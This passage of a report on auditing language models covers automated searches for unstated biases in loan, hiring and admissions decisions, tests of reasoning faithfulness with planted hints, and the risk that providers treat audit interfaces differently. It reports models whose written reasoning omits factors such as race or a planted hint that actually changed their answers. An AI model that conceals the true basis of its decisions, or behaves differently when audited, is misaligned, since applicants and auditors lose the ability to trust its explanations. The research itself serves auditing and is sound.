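The evidence that providers could game audits is much stronger than the evidence that they do. Apart from the Meta case, the incidents researchers cite are mostly unexplained discrepancies. Godinot and colleagues (2026) mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite differences between TikTok's official interface for researchers and its public one during the 2024 European elections. Such discrepancies can make an audit unreliable, but they could come from mistakes or routine updates. None of these incidents involves a provider altering a language model's answers to a fairness audit.

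This absence is only weak reassurance, because successful manipulation may leave no visible trace. Reuters could explain Meta's intentions only because it had the company's internal documents.

For an open-ended language model, the most practical defence is to buy access as an ordinary customer and send unpublished prompts that resemble real requests. This doesn't require the provider's cooperation, and comparing the replies with those from an official audit interface can reveal special treatment. The comparison should use many replies, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Holding back some prompts for later audits and writing new ones each time makes training on old prompts less likely to distort the results. Dated records of the replies and the model version help show when behaviour changed.

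Private information retrieval works better for tools that return a decision, such as whether to shortlist an applicant, than for tools that write replies. A provider could commit to whole replies, but the auditor would still need a way to score their content and tone. Cryptographic proofs could help confirm that customers and auditors are using the same model, but they would also need to cover any hidden instructions or filters, which can change the replies even when the model stays the same.

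## Finding influences that a model does not state

A model's written reasoning may not reveal a bias, even when nobody tries to hide it. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application from Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. The model rejected the version that described him as Caucasian, reasoning that the income was implausibly high for a janitor and might indicate fraud. It approved the version that described him as African American, citing his strong income.

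Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one version of the application, and neither mentions race. Comparing a single pair proves little, because a model can decide the same application differently on two runs. The evidence is that across 1,490 such pairs, the model approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often.

An *unverbalised bias* is a factor that systematically changes a model's decisions but that the model does not cite as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues require that changing the factor flips significantly more decisions one way than the other, according to McNemar's test. They also require that the model cites the factor in no more than 30% of the discordant pairs, which are the pairs where the decision flipped.

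Perturbation can also test the reasons a model does give. If a model's explanation cites an employment gap as the reason for a rejection, but the model still rejects the applicant when the gap is filled in on the application, the gap wasn't necessary for the decision, though it may have been one of several sufficient reasons.

### An automated search

A name swap tests a factor that the auditor already suspects. Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that also proposes the factors:

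1. *Propose factors.* The program sorts applications into 10 groups with similar text and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and lists details that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see the audited model's answers.
2. *Write the pairs.* A second model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that removes or reverses it.
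3. *Check the edits.* A third model rates up to 100 pairs per factor on whether anything else relevant changed. The program keeps the factor if at least 75% of the pairs pass.
4. *Drop openly cited factors.* The audited model decides some of the original applications. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the program drops that factor.
5. *Test the rest in stages.* The audited model decides 200 pairs per factor, then progressively more. The program drops any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of the discordant pairs, and tests whether the flips for the others favour one direction.

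Testing so many factors would produce false alarms, so the program applies a Bonferroni correction. In the hiring task, 90 factors passed the check on edits. Claude Sonnet 4 cited 19 of them. Each of the other 71 needed a p-value below 0.05/71, or about 0.0007. The program dropped another 46 because the model cited them when its decision flipped. Of the 25 left, six were significant.

Looking at the results after every stage creates further chances for a false alarm, so the program demands stronger evidence early on. If t is the share of the applications used so far, the threshold at that stage is

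2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that gives the final threshold when t = 1. With a final threshold of 0.0007, a factor needs a p-value below about 0.0000016 to pass halfway through. The program also abandons a factor if, after at least 25 discordant pairs, it has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost, and the main experiments cost about $5,000.

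### What the search found

The team tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table gives the number of models in which the search found each unstated influence.

| Task | Applications | Favoured women | Favoured minority ethnic groups | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish fluency (1) |
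| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | Fluent English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

Karvonen and Marks had already found effects of sex and race in hiring experiments, but the effects of language were new. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 points more often when the application was formal, and 4.8 points more often when its English was flawless instead of full of errors.

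The religion result comes from adding one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra approvals over 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

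QwQ-32B showed a 4.0-point preference for job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. To see whether this was a general preference for languages, the team tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect, which suggests that the models responded partly to ethnicity. But each test used only 200 pairs, and no result remained significant after correction. The team also didn't run these tests on QwQ-32B, the only model in which the search had found the preference.

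The search reported 52 results across all tasks and models, but many overlap. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's six results in hiring are four ways of signalling sex and two of signalling race. A third of the 52 also have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, which seems to contradict their statistical significance. This is probably because the team calculated the intervals with a formula for two separate groups of people, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide.

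A factor's absence from the results is weak evidence that it has no effect. When the team repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, it found an effect of gender every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. At the usual sample sizes, the search could reliably detect only effects of at least about 4 to 5 points. It found 34 of 40 biases that the team had secretly planted in Gemma 3 27B, but the team had planted them with instructions to always approve one group and reject the other, which is a much larger effect than most real ones.

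### When a factor counts as unstated

The 30% threshold leaves room for mistakes by the language model that checks the reasoning. On 100 responses, this checker agreed with human judges 84% of the time, and it more often counted an uncited factor as cited than the reverse. The choice of threshold matters little for most factors, because models tend to cite a factor either often or rarely. Of 1,185 cases in which changing a factor flipped some decisions, only 8.2% had a citation rate between 20% and 40%. Still, a model can cite an "unstated" factor in up to 30% of the decisions that flipped.

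The search is designed to omit factors that the model often cites, and these can include some of the strongest influences. In one hiring test, fluent English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the search did not report it because the model cited it in 79% of its responses. An employer who wants to know which factors most affect a model's decisions also needs to look at the cited ones.

Cases where a model mentions a factor only to dismiss it are harder to handle. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' demographics in loan decisions and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The team's definition counts such a dismissal as citing the factor. If race changed the decision, the dismissal would be false, and the filter would remove a case that an auditor of stated reasons should investigate.

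### Limits of the proposals and the edits

The search can test only what its first model proposes. That model reads 30 applications and may not propose a factor that an experienced loan officer would suspect. Auditors can add their own factors, but neither people nor models can list every possible influence.

Some factors are also hard to edit separately. To make a job applicant seem older, the program added jobs from 20 years earlier, which also gave the applicant more experience. To lengthen a résumé, it added new achievements. The check on edits removed 65% of the factors proposed for the hiring task, including these two. This prevents misleading results, but the audit would miss any preference the model has for long résumés.

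Even a clear result doesn't show that an influence is unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence and leave the moral judgement to the auditor. In a further test on Gemma 2 9B, the search found only one unstated factor, a smaller loan relative to income, which a lender has good reason to consider. The preference for flawless English is harder to defend in lending, since grammatical errors have little to do with repaying a loan and may be a proxy for national origin. The same preference would be reasonable when hiring an editor.

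### Two factors at once

Changing one factor at a time can miss an *interaction*, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose a model decides whom to interview for equal numbers of engineering and nursing jobs, with these invented results:

| | Engineering | Nursing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women interviewed | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Men interviewed | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Women minus men | −20 points | +20 points | 0 |

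If an auditor swaps the applicant's sex in 100 applications for each job, the model will favour men by 20 applicants in engineering and women by 20 in nursing. McNemar's test on all 200 pairs will find no bias, although the model discriminates in both jobs. Swapping the job while ignoring sex will find nothing either. The interaction is the difference between the two gaps:

20 − (−20) = 40 points

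Arcuschin and colleagues could not check for this pattern because their hiring task used a single software job. They acknowledge that the preference for women might differ for a job such as nursing.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. The 71 factors that remained for Claude Sonnet 4 in hiring would make 2,485 combinations of two, each requiring four versions of every application. Interactions also take more data to detect. If the applications are split evenly between two jobs, detecting a difference between the two jobs' gaps takes about four times as many pairs as detecting an average gap of the same size. An auditor can instead choose a few combinations in advance, such as sex and occupation, and make sure the sample has enough cases of each.

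### Working backwards from a strange answer

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) start from a model's behaviour instead of a list of factors. Their program collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, and an investigating model looks for something unexpected in them. That model then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model answered 2 to 9. The inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggests a range, but the code didn't use them that way. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names and in 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b". An investigation like this costs $1 to $2.

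This approach can find causes that nobody would have thought to list, but it works best for large effects. A single loan decision seldom looks strange, and a preference of 3.7 points shows up only across thousands of applications.

Karvonen and colleagues used the same experiments to test three tools for interpreting a model's activations. They gave a second model a transcript and asked whether a certain edit would change the first model's behaviour. The tools did not improve these predictions. The tools' descriptions often included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. Anyone who can run the edited prompt can check directly whether the edit changes the behaviour.

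### Swapping the political side of a request

Auditors can swap many things other than a person's group. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that changes the political side of a request, for example by asking about healthcare policy from a Democratic and then a Republican perspective. The company used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

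- *Even-handedness*: whether both replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.
- *Opposing perspectives*: whether a reply acknowledged the other side.
- *Refusals*: whether the model declined the request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. A model's ranking can differ across the three measures. Grok 4 almost never refused, while Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of the time. However, Opus acknowledged the other side in 46% of its replies, compared with 34% for Grok.

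This test is harder to interpret than a name swap, because the two replies should differ. If the evidence favours one side, an accurate model will have less to say in support of the other, and the score doesn't distinguish this from favouritism. The overall scores also don't show which side a model favoured.

The comparison between companies is also uneven because Anthropic ran its own models with their usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the result. It also used its own model as the grader, but this is less concerning because GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

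The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether politely evading one of the two requests counts as unequal treatment.

A swap can also change style. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for features that raise a reward model's score without improving the response. It used 50 pairs of responses to identify six such features, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

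### Planted hints

Researchers also use perturbation to test whether a model's reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Because they added the hint, they know which influence to look for in the reasoning.

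In the best-known study, Chen and others at Anthropic (2025) found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the rates depend on the test as well as the model.

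Acknowledgment also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged information from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. By a rough keyword count, they mentioned hints about 88% of the time in their reasoning but only 29% of the time in their final answers, so an auditor who sees only the final answers would miss most of these mentions.

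Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so the model may have switched some answers only because its answers vary between runs. In those cases the hint had no effect, and the model was right not to mention it. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. With no list of options to choose from, a model is unlikely to give the hint's wrong answer by chance.

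Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful, because any short explanation leaves something out. They sampled many responses to each question from three small models. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples made little difference. This is a fair point about faithfulness, but it doesn't help an applicant whose only explanation omits the deciding factor.

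Real influences are often less obvious than a professor's opinion. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The information appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, and was either summarised explicitly or left implicit in raw emails and notes. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to record the decision to tailor it if the information came from a tool or was implicit. Testing all four combinations also showed that making the preference explicit increased this recording more, on average, when the information was in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between messages and tools.

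A model that mentions using planted hints may still omit other influences. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), a black square marked the suggested answer. Models trained to reason at length mentioned using it 17% to 35% of the time, while the best of the other models did so 3% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same advantage in loan decisions by comparing QwQ-32B, which had this training, with a model built from the same base without it. Each model cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its decisions but omitted three, including the applicant's ethnicity.
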